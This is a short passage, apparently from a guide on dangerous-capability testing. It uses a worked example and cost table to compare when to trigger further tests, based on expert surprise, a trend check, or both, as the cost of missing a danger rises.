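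The best trigger depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose testers examine 1,000 results, of which 10 are dangerous. Experts are surprised by 60% of the dangerous results and 20% of the harmless ones. The trend check flags 50% of the dangerous results and 10% of the harmless ones. The costs below assume that the two signals are independent, that further tests always recognise a real danger, and that one set of further tests costs 1 unit.

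| When to run further tests | Sets of tests | Dangers missed | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Surprise and trend both give a warning | 23 | 7 | 163 | 723 | 7,023 |
| Trend gives a warning | 104 | 5 | 204 | 604 | 5,104 |
| Surprise gives a warning | 204 | 4 | 284 | 604 | 4,204 |
| Either gives a warning | 285 | 2 | 325 | 485 | 2,285 |
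| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If missing a dangerous capability is only 20 times as bad as running further tests, it is best to wait for both signals before testing. At 100 times, either signal should be enough. At 1,000 times, the developer should test everything and use surprise only to decide what to test first. In this example, even an unsurprising result has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, so experts' lack of surprise doesn't justify skipping the tests once a miss is more than about 200 times as bad as running them.
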